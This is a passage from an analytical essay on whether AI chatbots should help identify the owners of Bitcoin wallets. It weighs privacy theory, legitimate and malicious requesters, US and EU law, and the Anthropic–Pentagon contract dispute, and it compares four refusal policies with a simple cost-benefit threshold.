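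On Bitcoin, everyone normally receives every payment record, so reading that address A paid address B violates no norm. But the ledger is public so that anyone can check the payments, which doesn't require names. The name has to come from another setting. Suppose a woman posts an address on a knitting forum to collect tips for her patterns. The forum's members learn where to send a tip. A burglar who combines the post with the ledger and her public profile learns that a particular person in a particular town controls $400,000. She published each fact, but giving a burglar the combination fits the norms of neither the forum nor the ledger.

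People disagree about the ledger's norms. Chainalysis has been tracing payments since 2014, so someone who opens a wallet today joins a system where tracing is ordinary. If norms follow practice, any surveillance that lasted long enough would satisfy contextual integrity. To avoid this, Nissenbaum treats existing norms as a starting point, then asks whether a practice serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it. Naming a stranger because they are rich fails this test, but tracing stolen coins plausibly passes, because a payment system works better when theft is hard.

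This second step depends on what one thinks a public ledger is for. Torpey quotes a Hong Kong financial regulator, Raymond Chan, who called the ledger's permanent trail valuable evidence and imagined an AI agent that would combine blockchain tracing with customer records and rapid freezing of funds. Torpey himself draws a bleaker conclusion, that banks are now more private than cryptocurrency, because a bank doesn't publish its customers' payments and outsiders need legal power to demand them.

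Developers therefore can't use contextual integrity to decide which tracing to allow on the ledger. But it gives them a good reason to reject "the data are public" as a complete defence and to consider who will receive the answer.

### Honest people with the same request

A theft victim, a journalist, a person checking their own exposure and a compliance officer who screens an exchange's customers for fraud and sanctions may all make much the same request as a stalker. The case against refusal is that they probably far outnumber stalkers, and many of them can't afford a professional investigator.

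Most people with a legitimate reason to trace payments don't need a model to name a private person. A theft victim needs to know which exchange received the stolen coins, so that police can ask it to freeze them and identify the account holder. A compliance officer needs to know whether a payment came from a sanctioned service. A model could help both by identifying only the exchange or service.

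Someone auditing their own exposure already knows who owns the address. They could prove that they control it by signing a message with its private key, and the model could then search for information that links it to them. A thief who stole the key could pass the same test, but could already take the coins.

Proving a theft is much harder than proving a payment. Anyone can send a dollar to a rich wallet, show that they made the payment, and claim they were scammed. If the model then named the recipient, a robber could identify wealthy targets for a dollar each. Tracing the money only as far as the exchange prevents this, because the exchange won't give a customer's name to someone who merely says they were robbed.

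This compromise serves journalists worst, because they may have no story without the name. A reporter tracing bribes to a secret wallet gains little from learning that the coins passed through an exchange that won't talk to the press. Verified accounts for newsrooms would help large publications more than freelancers, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

### When others already have the capability

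One developer's refusal doesn't remove a capability that others sell. Tracing firms already offer AI agents, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is buying tracing software. According to Torpey, the agency asked vendors whether investigators could flag a wallet so that exchanges would get an automatic alert when its funds moved. The argument against refusal is that if chatbots refuse, governments, tracing firms and criminals with open-weight models will still be able to unmask people, while ordinary users will lose that ability.

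Lermen and colleagues used a version of this argument when they decided to publish their results. They reasoned that any moderately sophisticated actor could already do what they did, and that silence would leave users unprotected. But they withheld their code because releasing it would have made the attack trivial to repeat. They evidently think a modest obstacle is worth keeping even when it won't stop an expert.

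Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot who owns a wallet because they want to rob or harass the owner. If the chatbot refuses, and 80 give up while 20 switch to a private model, the refusal has prevented 80 attempts, even if the other 20 got around it easily. These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how many people give up. The share is probably high among impulsive individuals and close to zero among intelligence agencies. The availability of other tools is therefore a poor argument against refusing an angry neighbour, although it is a good argument against relying on refusal to restrain a state.

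Unequal access is the more serious worry. In the Bitcoin Fog trial, the defence struggled to check the government's tracing software. A cheap agent could help a defendant's lawyer retrace the same payments, or help a reporter test a police claim. If a developer refused all blockchain tracing, they would lose that help while the prosecution kept its tools. But checking a trace rarely requires naming anyone new, so this worry counts more against refusing all tracing than against withholding names.

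### What US law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government. It determines what the government may do with financial records without a warrant, and therefore what a developer permits if it agrees to any lawful use of its model. It doesn't restrain a stalker or require a developer to refuse anything.

Two appeals courts have ruled that the government doesn't need a warrant to get an exchange's customer records. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Richard Gratkowski* (2020), a man who had paid an illegal website in bitcoin claimed a privacy interest in the Bitcoin ledger and his Coinbase records. The court applied the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. It relied on *United States v. Miller*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about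 bank records, and found Coinbase's records similar to a bank's. The judges also reasoned that the ledger shows only an amount and two addresses, that every Bitcoin user knows it is public, and that sending bitcoin takes a deliberate act.

Gratkowski also objected to the agents' use of "powerful and sophisticated software" on the ledger. The court answered that he had no privacy interest in the ledger for the software to intrude on. By that reasoning, the police would presumably not need a warrant to have an AI agent analyse the ledger either.

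The First Circuit reached the same result in *Harper* in 2024. James Harper argued that people choose Bitcoin for its anonymity. The judges replied that someone who announces payments to the world, even under a pseudonym, has no more reason to expect privacy than someone who pays through a bank. Law360's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Dispute Over 4th Amendment Search Of Financial Records* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, by then called *Harper v. Faulkender*, on 30 June 2025. That left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

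#### A new ruling on phone records

In June 2026 the Supreme Court (2026) weakened part of the reasoning behind both decisions. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery had Google find the phones near the scene. Google first gave them coded location records for 19 users, and the police narrowed the group to nine and then three before Google supplied any names. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though a third party held the data.

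The government had argued that users acted deliberately when they switched on Google's location feature. The Court rejected this argument because nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in. The Fifth and First Circuits had both cited a deliberate act by Coinbase's customers as a reason to deny them protection.

Their other main reason survives, because *Chatrie* repeats the Court's earlier view that location records reveal far more about a person than bank records do. Wostbrock argues in *Miller in a Cashless Society* that this contrast relies on an outdated picture of how people use money. That criticism is persuasive for a public ledger, where identifying someone can expose years of their payments, but *Miller* still binds the lower courts. As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to have applied *Chatrie* to cryptocurrency records. Data Privacy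 + Security Insider (2026) suggests that the third-party doctrine may keep weakening, and points to Justice Gorsuch's view that people can have property rights in records a company holds.

In *Chatrie*, the Court also recalled that following a suspect for a long time used to be so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, and reasoned that a new technology shouldn't take away the privacy people had reasonably relied on. Lermen and colleagues make much the same point about practical obscurity. A court could extend this reasoning to wallets, but so far the Supreme Court has applied it to people's movements and not to their payments.

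### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies as well as governments, covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. The law can therefore cover more data as linking addresses to their owners gets cheaper. An address that was too expensive to link in 2020 may count as personal data once an AI agent can link it for a few dollars. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that whether coded data is personal can depend on whether its holder can identify the people in it.

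The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles. It also warned that technical impossibility doesn't excuse breaking the rules, which is a serious problem for a ledger that can't erase anything. The guidelines interpret the GDPR without adding to it, and any final version may differ because the Board took comments until June 2025.

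Under the GDPR, someone who names a wallet's owner is handling that person's data and generally needs a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that the owner's rights don't outweigh. A theft victim might have such an interest, but a robber wouldn't. The regulation exempts purely personal activity and lets countries make exceptions for journalism. European law is therefore closer to judging each request by its purpose than to either a ban or open access. However, it was not written for chatbots, and it is open to dispute whether the developer or the user is responsible for a name that a model produces.

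### Anthropic and the Defense Department

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic refused a US government demand to accept "any lawful use" language in its contract. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department in January to put the language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept it.

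On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. According to S&P Global, the department argued that it couldn't let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency. This is a serious argument because elected governments answer to voters and courts, while a company's executives mostly don't. Anthropic was concerned that its products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it sued on 9 March.

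The courts have split, partly because the department acted under two different laws. In August, District Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Fortune (2026) reports that she found officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk.

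On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to hear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

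The dispute shows that a developer can refuse a government and that the government may respond with more than a cancelled contract. It also suggests that one company's refusal does little to limit what a state can do. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to competing AI providers. Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it objected to, but the published accounts don't show that the department gave up any use of AI as a result.

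Neither side's wording would settle whether a model should help unmask a wallet's owner. "Any lawful use" permits a lot because the law protects financial records so little. But a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" doesn't obviously cover an agency's request for the name of one American donor, or the names of a thousand foreign ones. A developer that wanted to refuse such requests would need a narrower and more explicit rule.

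### Four policies on four requests

A developer could have its model refuse all wallet tracing, trace payments but never name a private individual, judge each request by its purpose and evidence, or comply with every request. The table shows what each policy would do if the model followed it perfectly.

| Request | Refuse all | Never name private individuals | Judge purpose and evidence | Allow all |
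|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace one's own stolen coins | Refuses | Traces them to an exchange | Traces them, and may name the thief if the evidence is good | Traces them and names whoever seems to fit |
| Name a stranger behind a rich wallet | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, unless the asker lies well | Names them |
| Check a sanctioned entity | Refuses | Checks | Checks | Checks |
| Unmask a dissident's donor | Refuses | Refuses | Depends on whose evidence it accepts | Names them |

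Refusing every request protects the stranger and the donor, but the theft victim loses help that would have exposed nobody. It also makes sanctions checks harder for businesses that must do them by law, even though governments publish the names and some of the addresses on their sanctions lists. Allowing every request helps the victim and the compliance officer but leaves the stranger and the donor unprotected, and they get no warning.

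The real choice is between the two middle policies. Say that a share *q* of the people who ask for a name are honest, that a name brings an honest asker a benefit *B*, and that giving one to a dishonest asker does harm *H*. Supplying names does more good than harm only if

$$qB > (1-q)H, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If identifying someone for a malicious asker does 20 times as much harm as doing so for an honest asker does good, at least 20 out of 21 askers (about 95%) must be honest for answering to be worthwhile. Tracing coins only as far as an exchange gives a malicious asker much less. If the harm is then a tenth of the benefit, answering is worthwhile when at least about 9% of askers are honest. The ratios are guesses, and the calculation leaves out wrong identifications, which add harm even when the asker is honest and so raise the threshold.

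Never naming private individuals therefore looks like the best default for a chatbot open to anyone. The developer doesn't have to detect lies, and most honest users still get most of what they need. Judging requests by their purpose and evidence makes more sense for verified investigators and newsrooms, because checking their identity and their case can raise *q* above the threshold.

The default has drawbacks. Someone receiving death threats from a pseudonymous account would get help preserving evidence and contacting the police, but the model wouldn't identify the sender, and the police may do nothing. The rule is also hard to apply, because a model can't tell whether an unnamed owner is a private person or a corrupt minister until it has identified them. By then it may have revealed the answer in its search results or its description. In practice, the model could label services and people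 on published lists, but would have to decline to search for the person behind any other wallet.

The donor is the hardest case for a policy based on evidence, because a government that has banned an opposition movement can produce a genuine court order describing a $20 donation as terrorist financing. The developer would have to decide which countries' courts to trust, and its own government might punish it for that decision. With a rule against naming any private donor, the developer would not have to decide, but it would also have to refuse an investigator pursuing someone who really does finance terrorism. A donor who has been named cannot become anonymous again, whereas the investigator can usually go to an exchange or a tracing firm instead.
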